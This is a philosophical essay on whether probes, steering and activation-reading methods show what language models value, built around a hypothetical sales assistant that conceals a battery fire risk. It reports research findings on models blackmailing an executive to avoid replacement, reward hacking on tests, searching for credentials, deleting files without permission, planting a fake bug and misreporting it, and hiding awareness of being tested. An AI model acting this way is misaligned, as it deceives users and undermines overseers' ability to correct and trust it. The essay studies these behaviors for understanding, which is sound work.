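Both readings assume that the preference vector has something to do with wanting. Williams argues that experiments of this sort usually leave several other interpretations open. Williams's review is about valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, and it covers "functional" valence, a state that plays the same role whether or not anything feels it. Finding an internal state that varies systematically with good and bad situations isn't enough to establish functional valence, because the state could instead be a desire, a belief about what is valuable, a representation of how some character feels, or something peculiar to language models that has no familiar name.

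Confidence is another candidate, and the best one for the value axis. Williams says much the same about a similar direction that Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov found by training a model on mazes. The direction seems to represent an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. People can feel more anxious the closer they get to what they want, and a calm chess player can know that she is winning without feeling any pleasure. Whether things are going well is also a separate question from what one wants. The battery assistant could be just as confident of closing a sale as of talking a customer out of one.

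The preference vector may partly reflect confidence, since a model might choose tasks it expects to do well, and Gemma does like math. But expected success can't be the only thing that raises the probe's scores. Telling Gemma that it hates cheese makes it choose cheese tasks less often and lowers the probe's scores for them, yet it doesn't get any worse at writing about cheese.

Belief about value is harder to separate from desire. On Smith's theory, a state that represents a task as worth doing would be a belief that there is reason to do it. To tell this belief apart from a desire to do the task, we need a case where the two conflict. Kross may be such a case by accident. His prompt says that he has no redeeming qualities and knows it, which suggests that he enjoys cruelty without thinking it is good. The reading still rises for harmful replies. This is slight evidence that the reading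 tracks desire rather than moral belief, although a character can think he has reason to do what he enjoys. A better test would use a character who sincerely condemns his own craving, and check whether the reading follows the craving or the condemnation.

Williams considers Gilg and colleagues' work the best evidence so far for something close to a common currency, a single scale that a system uses to compare very different options and choose between them. Economists and neuroscientists have proposed that brains use such a scale to decide between, say, resting and looking for food. The steering results in Gemma fit this interpretation, but removing the vector barely changed the model's choices, so the vector can be at most part of the mechanism. A common currency is good evidence of preferences but weaker evidence of pleasure, since brains seem to use similar scales for directing attention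 and forming habits.

A consistent ranking is also weaker evidence of valuing than it may seem. A person can rank a hundred holiday destinations consistently without valuing any of them in the way they value a friend. Gilg and colleagues' utilities record only which task a model picks when it must pick one, not whether it would give something up to protect what it prefers, or try to repair it after damaging it.

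Role-play raises a different doubt, because an actor playing a man in pain needs to keep track of the man's pain but isn't in pain. Williams cites a study in which Anthropic researchers found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model used the same directions for its own emotions as for those of users and fictional characters. Williams takes this as a sign that the directions may be closer to beliefs about how someone feels than to feelings. Nobody seems to have run the matching test on the preference vector. A researcher would tell a model that the *user* adores cheese and see whether the reading for cheese tasks rises by as much as when the model itself is supposed to adore it. If it did, the vector would represent what somebody likes, whether or not that somebody is the model.

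One might object that a model which plays a character consistently enough might as well be that character. Williams grants that a model merely acting out its feelings could do plenty of damage, but thinks the difference between acting and sincerity still matters for safety, because an actor and a sincere agent should behave differently in some situations. If the battery assistant is only playing a salesperson, something should make it stop, as a real danger would make an actor stop. A superficialist can accept this test without deciding what underlies the assistant's behavior, since the result depends on what the assistant would do. If nothing would make the assistant stop acting like a salesperson, the superficialist has no reason to say it is only playing one.

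## What steering shows about dispositions

An engineer can test what would make the battery assistant stop acting like a salesperson without waiting for the right customer, by adding an honesty vector to its activations and asking about fires again. Suppose the assistant now answers that the cells can ignite above 60 degrees. Whether this shows that the assistant was honest all along but held back by its sales target depends on how the engineer steered it and whose disposition the new answer manifests.

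### The operation and its controls

Steering replaces an activation x with

x′ = x + d v,

where v is a direction and d is the dose. A negative dose pushes the opposite way, and a dose of zero changes nothing. Activations are larger in some models than in others, so researchers usually scale the push to the model. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, add

d ρ R (v / |v|).

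Here R is the typical length of an activation, ρ is the strongest push as a fraction of that length, and the dose d runs from −1 to 1. They chose ρ for each model so that the model still wrote coherent text. Suppose v is (3, 4), which has length 5, R is 100 and ρ is 0.3. A dose of 0.5 adds (9, 12), a vector of length 15 in the direction of v, so the activation (50, −20) becomes (59, −8).

Any large push can change what a model writes, so a sound experiment also needs to test random vectors of the same length. If random vectors make the assistant mention fires as often as the honesty vector does, the honesty vector's direction didn't matter. Researchers should both add and subtract each vector. Berg and Kaiser tried vectors for neutral contrasts, such as large and small, and some moved the model's choices the same way whether they were added or subtracted, so the effect seems to come from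 disturbing the model rather than from the concept.

Testing only one steering strength can also mislead. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a session in which the model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. The researchers steered along a direction associated with unsafe and risky code. Steering away from it made the model do the task by ordinary means. Steering moderately toward it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering made misbehavior more common and stronger steering led to refusals. Someone who tested only one strength could have concluded that the direction causes misbehavior or that it prevents it, depending on the strength.

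### Masks and finks

On the simplest account of dispositions, the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed at a given time to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s at that time. This is roughly how David Lewis states the analysis in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). For example, a wire is live if it would conduct electricity when a conductor touched it.

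Finks are another difficulty for this analysis, besides masks such as the packing around a fragile glass. A fink changes the disposition as soon as anyone tests it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes C. B. Martin's example of a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if touched, so under the simple analysis it is live, even though it is dead until the test begins. In reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead, much as a circuit breaker does.

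Lewis's solution is to look for a causal basis, an intrinsic property B that would join with the stimulus to cause the response if the thing kept B for long enough. The dead wire has no such property until the device supplies one. This helps with finks but not so clearly with masks, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure and still doesn't break.

An engineer who switches on the honesty vector whenever a customer asks about fires acts like Martin's device. The assistant warns the customer, but an exact copy with the same weights and instructions but no engineer would not. Lewis would conclude that the assistant lacks the disposition to warn, because he thinks exact duplicates have the same dispositions. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen would disagree, since they hold that a wire connected to the device is disposed to conduct.

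This dispute matters less to the engineer than being clear about which system she means. If the company leaves the vector on permanently, it has in effect changed one of the model's fixed parameters. On either view, the resulting system is disposed to warn, but it is a different system from the one customers talked to last month.

The unsteered assistant was also always disposed to warn customers *if someone added this vector*, but that disposition shows little about what it valued. Similarly, a surgeon can make a patient's hand close by stimulating her motor cortex, and this doesn't show that she wanted to hold something. The dispositions that make up valuing honesty are responses to questions, temptations and mistakes, rather than to vectors an engineer adds.

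### The antidepressant and the love potion

Steering can nevertheless reveal a disposition that was there before. In Jahn and Beck's example, the drug that cures Barak's depression seems to remove a mask because its effects aren't specific to Abby. A depressed man who had never cared for her wouldn't start to after taking it, whereas Barak would presumably recover his particular affection for her, including their old jokes and his knowledge of what she needs. A love potion would make either man affectionate toward Abby, but it would supply the affection instead of uncovering it. If the potion wore off whenever Barak left the room, it would be a fink.

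Steering can also do less than the potion. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man hates styrofoam so much that he tears up any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dish would break if struck, but not because it is fragile. Philosophers call this mimicking a disposition. Similarly, a vector that just makes words about fire more likely could produce a warning, but that warning would show only that the engineer can control the assistant's output.

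The engineer can tell these possibilities apart by changing the test. The table shows what to expect if the sales target is the suspected mask.

| What the honesty vector did | Sales target deleted, no vector | Vector on, question about a battery that is safe | Vector on, question about a different fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a mask | Admits the danger | Says it is safe | Admits the fault |
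| Acted as a fink | Still denies the danger | Says it is safe | Admits the fault |
| Drove the output | Still denies the danger | Warns of fires anyway | Denies the fault |

Real results will probably be less clear. A vector could remove a mask at low strength and produce the output itself at high strength. Even the best result would show only that the sales target masked a disposition to tell customers the truth, not that the assistant valued honesty.

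The steered answer shows that the unsteered assistant had the figure of 60 degrees in a form it could report, which is more than a probe can show. The engineer used the same vector for every product, so the vector can't have contained the figure. It must have come from the assistant's own processing of the product sheet. A vague reply, such as that any battery can be dangerous, wouldn't show even this much.

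### Hidden valence

In most steering experiments, the vector is still active when the model responds, so it is hard to rule out that the vector drove the response. Berg and Kaiser avoided this problem by switching the vector off before the model chose. They built a valence vector by taking the average activation for passages about states such as contentment and relief, and subtracting the average for passages about states such as distress and dread.

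A model visited two "zones" with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. The researchers steered it only during its visits to one of the zones. Then they turned steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in. The more positive the steering dose had been, the more the model favored the steered zone. This could have been because steering had made its descriptions of that zone more cheerful, and the model could read those descriptions when choosing.

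In a second version, the model therefore wrote all its descriptions without steering. A language model keeps a cache of intermediate results from the text it has already processed, and uses them to write the next word. The researchers rebuilt this cache from the same text, adding the vector only over the passages about one zone. The visible words were now identical at every dose, but the model's choice still shifted. In one conversation with OLMo-2-32B, the odds in favor of the steered zone rose from about 6:1 to about 34:1.

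The effect was robust in five of the seven models, all except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Gemma-3-27B is the model whose choices responded so strongly to steering along the preference vector. In the other five, random directions of equal length and the neutral contrasts had smaller effects. The effect reversed when the question was which zone to avoid, so the vector wasn't simply making the zone's name more likely. Full doses were large, at 30% of the typical activation in OLMo-2 and 70% in Mistral-Small-24B. But the researchers also tried much weaker doses in three models, and could still detect the effect at a thirty-second of full strength.

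The model had no prior preference between the zones, so the steering created one rather than revealing one. But the model already had the tendency to favor a place associated with something good. Berg and Kaiser in effect tested this by applying the same vector to four versions of OLMo-2 from successive stages of training. The vector had almost no effect on the base model's choices, and most of the effect appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The direction for valence had hardly changed between these stages, but the model had come to use it differently.

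It is less clear that the model was acting on how *it* had felt. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that someone called Maya visited the zones, and steered the model during her visits. This moved the model's own choice about as much as steering it during its own visits had. The ratios of the two effects were 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models they tested, though other wordings of the question gave ratios from 0.64 to 1.22. When Maya and the model both visited the zones in one conversation, the model gave her visits somewhat less weight than its own, with ratios of 0.88 and 0.80 in two models. They also asked which zone a third person, Sam, would choose, having visited neither. Steering moved the prediction about Sam at least as much as it moved the model's own choice.

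Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steered state mainly becomes a value of the zone, which anyone choosing picks up. By contrast, someone who had a miserable evening at a restaurant might avoid it, and so might a friend who heard about it, but neither would expect a stranger to stay away. A tendency to choose what one represents as good is part of the pattern for valuing, so the experiment gives some support to the idea that these models have that part, but little to the claim that they care about their own states.

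A further experiment, on OLMo-2 alone, comes closer to that claim. The researchers told the model that they were applying an unspecified "adjustment" to it, and gave it tools to apply the adjustment or clear it. The model cleared negative steering on about 35% of turns at full dose and 21% at half dose, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for positive steering. It didn't seek out the positive state. It applied it in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly more than the 10% without steering. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that this design can't separate the effect of the hidden state from the effect of the text the model had just written. A model pushed toward writing about trouble might be more likely to use any tool called "reset". A reset tool that did nothing would be a useful control.

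### Calm, desperation and misbehavior

A vector's name can be a poor guide to which disposition it affects, even when steering reliably changes behavior. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along its directions for emotions. In one test, an AI assistant at a company learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Another measured reward hacking, which here meant using a trick to make code pass impossible tests. The table gives the rate of each behavior under steering.

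| Behavior | Toward "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Toward "calm" | Away from "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, at 5% of typical activation size | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Reward hacking, at 10% | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

These results suggest that a calm model is safer, but a lower rate of blackmail didn't always mean better conduct. Pushing twice as hard away from "calm" often made the model email the whole company about the affair, which didn't count as blackmail. Steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so pleasant and unpleasant emotions don't simply have opposite effects.

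Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview suggest the opposite. The researchers took real coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each transcript off just before that point and let the model continue under steering. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while vectors for frustration, paranoia, and traits like "perfectionist" and "cautious" made them less common. But Anthropic also reports that activity along the "desperate" vector sometimes rose before the model resorted to reward hacking.

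The findings conflict less than they seem to. The finding about desperation in Mythos is a correlation, and deleting files is a different kind of misbehavior from cheating on a test. Anthropic found that the pleasant emotions made the model deliberate less before acting, and that deliberation usually protected against destructive actions. But in the blackmail test, deliberation often led the model to make the threat. Calm could therefore make destructive actions more likely and blackmail less likely.

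A more radical explanation, from Peiris (2026) in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, is that the vectors may track situations, such as having no options left or having a clear path ahead, and line up with emotions only because people describe such situations in emotional language. This would explain why paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a trait, had the same effect, since both go with situations that call for care. Peiris proposes testing this on episodes that Anthropic analyzed with other tools, in which Mythos hid what it had done. If the emotion vectors were inactive in those episodes while directions for concealment were active, the emotion vectors would be missing something important.

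Peiris's suggestion also changes how we should interpret the honesty vector, which may track being in a situation where people expect the truth, such as testifying in court. Adding the vector would then be more like telling the assistant that the customer is a fire inspector than like giving it a new character. The steered answer would show the unsteered assistant's existing disposition to admit the danger in that kind of situation.

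### A causal role and a map

Representationalists require a belief or desire to have the right causes and effects, and a probe can't show that a state has them. Steering can supply part of that evidence. Berg and Kaiser's experiment is especially useful because it changed a hidden state without changing the text, and the model's choice changed accordingly. But adding a state only shows what it can do, which may differ from what it normally does. In Gemma, for example, adding the preference vector controlled the model's choices, but removing it barely affected them.

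Lewis describes a related problem. A glass might be fragile because of one property, but lose that property and gain another as soon as someone strikes it. It would break, but its breaking wouldn't manifest the fragility it had before. Similarly, the assistant might admit the danger to an inspector through one mechanism ordinarily and through another under steering. On the layer account, the engineer would then have found a state that can produce honesty, but not the state that is the assistant's valuing of honesty.

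A superficialist can use steering to look for dispositions that ordinary conversations haven't yet revealed, without needing to know which mechanism was at work. Suppose the assistant starts to admit the danger when the engineer adds 3 units of the honesty vector. The engineer then turns steering off and measures how far different customers' messages move the activations in that direction. A question about the warranty moves them by 0.5, and a remark that the battery will go in a nursery moves them by 4. The engineer can then predict that the assistant will warn the customer who mentioned the nursery but not the one who asked about the warranty. If the assistant needed 40 units, and no message ever moved the activations by more than 5, its honesty under steering would be very little evidence of how it treats customers.

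The engineer still has to test the nursery message without the vector, because a message changes the activations in many ways besides moving them along one direction, and any of those changes could stop the assistant from giving the warning. If the assistant tells the parent that the battery is safe, a superficialist will count that answer as evidence against the claim that it values safety, regardless of the steering result.

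## Unspoken thoughts in a model's activations

Suppose a parent tells the battery assistant that the unit will go in a nursery, and the assistant replies that it is safe. But reading the word "nursery" put the assistant in a state where one more question would have made it talk about fire. If a friend had been in that state, we would say the thought of fire had crossed her mind, and a superficialist would count this as part of how she is disposed to think. With a language model, it is less obvious whether such a state belongs to the pattern of dispositions or to the underlying mechanism. Anthropic published two methods for finding such states in 2026. One lists words a model is ready to output, and the other describes an activation in sentences.

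### Words a model is poised to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-lens picks out internal states by their effect on the words the model outputs, so unlike a truth probe, it doesn't need statements that researchers have labeled true or false.

The researchers start with an activation at some layer and work out what a very small change to each of its numbers would do. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation, both at that point in the text and at every later point. A table of these effects is called a Jacobian. In a single prompt, the effects depend heavily on what the model happens to be doing there, so the researchers average them over many positions in a thousand prompts:

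J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

A model already has a fixed matrix, W, that turns its final activation into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens gives an activation h the scores

W J h,

and the words with the highest scores are the ones that h would, on average, make the model say now or later.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Raising the first by 1 raises the score for "fire" by 4 in a conversation about batteries, by 2 in a story about camping and by 0 in a salad recipe, for an average of 2. Raising the second by 1 changes the score by 6, −6 and 0 in the same three texts, for an average of 0. The lens therefore gives "fire" the weights (2, 0), and an activation of (3, 5) scores 3 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 6. The second number has large effects in particular texts, but on average it doesn't make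 the model more likely to say "fire".

Each word gets its own set of weights, which is a direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as everything one can build by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they studied, the lens began to show sensible words about a third of the way through the layers. In the last few layers, it mostly showed the word the model was about to write.

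### What the unspoken words do

The method is built from effects on speech, so it should predict what the model says, and it does. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" scored highly just before the answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model said "Rugby". In another test, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the direction for "lightning" while it read the user's message. The model mentioned lightning only when it reported what it had detected, not earlier in its reply. The added direction acted like something the model could mention when relevant, rather than an urge to say the word.

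The model could also call up a concept when instructed to. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", the lens showed "orange" partway through "crookedly". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to focus on it, but more often than when the instructions didn't mention it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear have trouble keeping it out of mind.

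The model also reasons with these words. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to come up with "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The lens showed "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

To test whether any direction carrying the concept would have worked as well, the researchers found directions for concepts by other means, split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and exchanged the parts separately. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation for the naming task and roughly 10% to 15% for the reasoning task. The table shows how often each exchange worked.

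| Task | J-space part exchanged | Remainder exchanged | Remainder exchanged, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item it thought of (new item among the five likeliest answers) | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-step question (new answer the likeliest) | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The last column suggests that the remainder had most of its effect by putting the concept back into the J-space.

Some abilities don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A model also has to keep track of a line's length to break it in the right place, yet the lens showed no numbers while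 it did this. Numbers appeared only when answering a question required the count.

Does the altered model believe* that the passage is in Spanish? Someone like Quilty-Dunn or Mandelbaum could say that it stores the right answer for writing and the wrong one for answering questions. A superficialist can describe the same split without answering yes or no, since the model is disposed to treat the passage as French when it answers questions and as Spanish when it writes. That makes it an unusually clean in-between case, because the researchers know exactly what they changed.

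### Reading the blackmail test

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to audit Sonnet 4.5 in the kind of blackmail test that Sofroniew and colleagues used in their steering experiments. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the executive's affair, and "threat" and "survival" when the model read that it would be shut down.

A list like this shows which concepts are active but not how they fit together, so "leverage" could be part of the thought that the model has leverage or of the thought that using it would be wrong. Someone reading a crime novel would have much the same words in mind without planning a crime. In 180 runs across six versions of the scenario, the model never attempted blackmail.

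The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". To see whether this suspicion affected the model's behavior, the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and fragments related to tests and pretence. The model then said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The removal included the directions for "fake" and "hypoth", which a model presumably also uses for thoughts unrelated to tests, so it may have taken away more than the suspicion. Even so, it revealed a disposition that the unaltered model had not shown in these scenarios.

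Another experiment, more directly about honesty, tested whether changing what a model would say if interrupted also changes how it behaves when nobody interrupts it, as it should if silent reasoning uses the same states as speech. The researchers took unfinished tasks, added a question such as what would be the most honest thing to do now, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on thoughtful answers to such questions. Then they tested it without asking the question. In one test, the transcript showed an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself, and the model had to write a progress report. On a scale from 0 for openly admitting this to 1 for presenting the bug as real, training lowered the model's average from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, such as "honestly", raised the trained model's average to 0.22 but left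 the untrained model's at 0.25. In a second test, which used role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, the removal undid only part of the improvement.

This should interest a superficialist, because valuing honesty includes both what a person would say on reflection and what they do unprompted, and the two often differ. Here, training what the model would say on reflection also changed some of what it does unprompted. Two tests are far too little to show that Haiku values* honesty. But if "honest" didn't appear in the lens, that wouldn't show that a model lacked the value either. Most honest people don't think about honesty when they give someone directions, and the line-length result suggests that well-practiced behavior can bypass the J-space.

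### Describing an activation in sentences

The J-lens can identify only concepts that have a one-word name. "Prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model will read, appears as two separate words. Two months earlier, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had described a more expressive method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

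A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training reduces the average of

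‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between them. Suppose that guessing the average activation every time would give an error of 1, and the two networks together get it down to 0.3. The description has then preserved 70% of the variation. The networks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 60% to 80%.

This score doesn't reward a description for being true or readable. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both networks on summaries written by another Claude model, and they penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from ordinary language. They had prompted that Claude model to say what a model reading the text must be "thinking about". The verbalizer may therefore have learned what such thoughts are supposed to sound like, as well as how to read them.

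One case from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6 shows what the method can add to a truth probe. A user asked for a sum whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception at the misreported answer but not at the words leading up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and hadn't planned to deceive. An engineer who found that the battery assistant represented its finished sentence as false would also want to know whether it had planned to deceive or had only noticed the problem as it wrote.

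### Did Opus 4.6 suspect a test?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for unspoken test awareness, which can change how a model behaves. They took 50 random points from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated a description of the activation at each point, and had another model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a response as showing test awareness if at least one description did.

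By this measure, awareness of being tested appeared in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations on its website.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when that belief should change. The measure was higher on evaluations than in real use. Steering the model toward a representation of being tested raised the measure and steering it away lowered it, including on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic, for instance by turning an exam question into a message from a chemist with a puzzling sample, lowered the measure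 or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These checks make it likely that the method detects something about test awareness, but they don't establish how often the model is aware. An awareness rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is being tested a fifth of the time. The rule that one description in 50 is enough to count a response is also arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested, apparently because the 50 points rarely fell in the passage where it said so.

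The descriptions can also be false. Given a prompt about a carrot and a rabbit, the verbalizer quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more reliable than isolated ones. But the researchers could check this only for claims about the text, and claims about what the model is thinking are much harder to verify. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could infer something from an activation that the original model never inferred. It also writes about 500 words or word fragments for each activation, which makes it too slow to be practical for reading every point in a long transcript.

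### Is a poised word part of the surface?

The case for counting these states as surface is strongest for the J-lens, because it identifies a state by what it would lead the model to say, and a readiness to say something is a disposition. One of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* even mentions a state that makes a later output easier, and a high J-lens score is a fairly direct measure of that.

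On the other hand, the direction for "fire" is a list of numbers at one layer of one model, and Schwitzgebel explicitly places low-level functional architecture below the surface. His superficial facts are also supposed to be readily observable, but finding this direction requires access to the model's weights and a large calculation. The second objection is weaker, because he counts your friend's private opinion of your boyfriend as part of the surface, even though nobody else can readily observe it.

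The conflict mostly disappears if we distinguish a disposition from whatever realizes it. When the parent mentions the nursery, the assistant becomes ready to bring up fire, to infer that the unit should go elsewhere and to change a plan that puts it next to a crib. This readiness is a cognitive disposition. The list of numbers only realizes it, as a particular arrangement of molecules realizes a glass's fragility. If retraining replaced the list with a different one that had all the same effects, the assistant would be disposed to think exactly as before. If the engineer copied the original list into a model whose later layers ignored it, that model would have the numbers without the readiness.

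Schwitzgebel touches on this choice when he mentions the debate between role functionalism and realizer functionalism, which he calls a "metaphysical rabbit-hole". Role functionalists say that being in pain is being in some state that plays the role of pain. Realizer functionalists say that pain is the particular state that plays that role in a given kind of creature. To say that an alien with a completely different architecture can share our beliefs, a superficialist has to accept role functionalism.

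The J-lens is only indirect evidence of the role because it averages over a thousand unrelated prompts. Its scores describe what an activation tends to make the model say in general, which may differ from what the model is disposed to say in the current conversation. This difference matters in an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They found which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the other one. Just after that choice, the word "BUT" scored highly, much higher than after a choice the model agreed with or after a factual error. Yet the model then argued for the imposed choice 88% of the time and never defended its original preference.

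Whether a superficialist can say that the model privately objected depends on what else the model would have done. If it would have admitted to reservations when asked whether it stood by the answer, or would have chosen differently the next time, then "BUT" was a sign of a real disposition to object, which the words already written had masked. If it would have defended the imposed choice however anyone asked, "BUT" would be more like Andi's stored sentence about giraffes, which had almost no effects.

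A description from a natural language autoencoder needs even more support of this kind, because training rewards it for helping to rebuild the whole activation, whether or not the model uses what it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provided some of that support in a toy example. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model gave odd numbers much more often. So the description had captured something that affected the choice, although the model's behavior on this prompt was fragile and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce it through the public version.

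### Is this just functionalism?

Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. If a superficialist counts unspoken states because of their role, superficialism may seem to have become functionalism. That would be awkward, since many representationalists are functionalists too.

The answer depends on what has the role. A restaurant may reliably serve dinner within twenty minutes because one cook is very fast or because four slow ones share the work, so calling the restaurant quick doesn't imply that any cook is fast. Similarly, Schwitzgebel describes dispositionalism as a claim about a pattern that *a person* has, and representationalism as a claim about the causal role that some *content* plays in the person's cognition. Owens (2014) distinguishes the two more sharply in a doctoral thesis, arguing that we never ascribe a disposition by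 picking out an inner state with a causal role. On Owens's view, talk of beliefs and desires describes a person's whole profile of dispositions at once. This goes further than Schwitzgebel, who gives each attitude its own stereotype.

Two assistants that would say, infer and plan exactly the same things about fire could still represent it differently. One might have a single direction that supplies the concept to every process that uses it, while the other spreads the concept over hundreds of components, none of which represents fire by itself. A functionalist about inner parts could say that only the first has the belief, but a superficialist has to say that both believe* the same thing. The second assistant isn't far-fetched, since Gemma still made nearly all the same choices after researchers removed its preference vector.

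This is a real difference, but it doesn't put superficialism outside functionalism. Schwitzgebel eliminates cognitive terms in a way that functionalists also use, and his view is reasonably close to a role functionalism about whole agents, with conscious experience added. Whether we call it functionalism matters little. It is harder to settle how finely a superficialist may describe an agent's cognitive dispositions, because a detailed enough description of what an agent tends to think next would amount to a description of its architecture.

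Arithmetic shows how the problem arises. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Another model might double 4 and 17 first, going through 8 and 34. Both end up believing* that the answer is 49. If someone could interrupt them and ask what they had so far, they would give different replies, so the difference does reach the surface. But it isn't part of what we mean when we say that someone believes the answer is 49. For values, too, the stereotype of the attitude determines how much detail matters. Part of valuing honesty is noticing that a remark would mislead a customer, whether that happens at layer 40 or layer 50.

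### Inner speech

So far this section has treated the unspoken words as cognitive dispositions, which are all that belief* requires. Schwitzgebel's full account also includes dispositions to have experiences, such as inner speech. A few unspoken words that a model can report, summon and reason with look much like inner speech, but they would be inner speech in his sense only if the model experienced them.

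Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. Their claim is about access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. They modeled their tests on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes. Two of the neuroscientists who developed that theory, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, hold that being conscious of something is just having it in the workspace, so a machine could in principle be conscious. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues find that the J-space meets one of their two criteria, global availability, and shows preliminary signs of the other, self-monitoring. They still advise caution, because the model lacks a body and a lasting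 memory of events, and has little of the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought going in the brain. Even if a model had all of these, philosophers who think that experience is more than availability would not be persuaded that it has experiences.

The model's descriptions of itself don't settle the question either. Sonnet 4.5 normally describes its stream of consciousness in the language of experience, and removing the strongest J-space directions made these descriptions flat and mechanical. But removing them had the same effect on the model's descriptions of other people, such as someone opening a letter from a friend they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, not just the model's writing about itself.

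If models have experiences in the workspace, then when the assistant thinks of fire but tells the parent the battery is safe, its private thought would count against its believing what it said, just as a person's would. If models have no such experiences, the thought of fire is still part of what the assistant believes*, but the assistant is at best an in-between believer on any subject, because it lacks those experiences.

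This matters more for valuing, because so much of valuing consists of feelings. In a test of Opus 4.6, the model looked for a bug in some code, failed to find one and decided to plant a fake. At that moment, the lens showed "panic". If the model felt panic at the prospect of deceiving someone, it would have part of the emotional pattern of a person who values honesty. But the panic might equally have been about failing the task. The lens also shows only that the model was ready to use the word, and people can have the word "panic" in mind while feeling calm.

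## How much internal evidence should count

Suppose the engineer learned everything the battery assistant would say, do, infer and plan in every situation it could meet. A layer theorist might still have a reason to use a probe to find out what the assistant values, but a superficialist would not, because there would be nothing left to learn about its values.

Let V be the claim that the assistant values honesty, D its complete profile of dispositions, and I any fact about its internal workings. A superficialist has to accept that

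P(V | D, I) = P(V | D).

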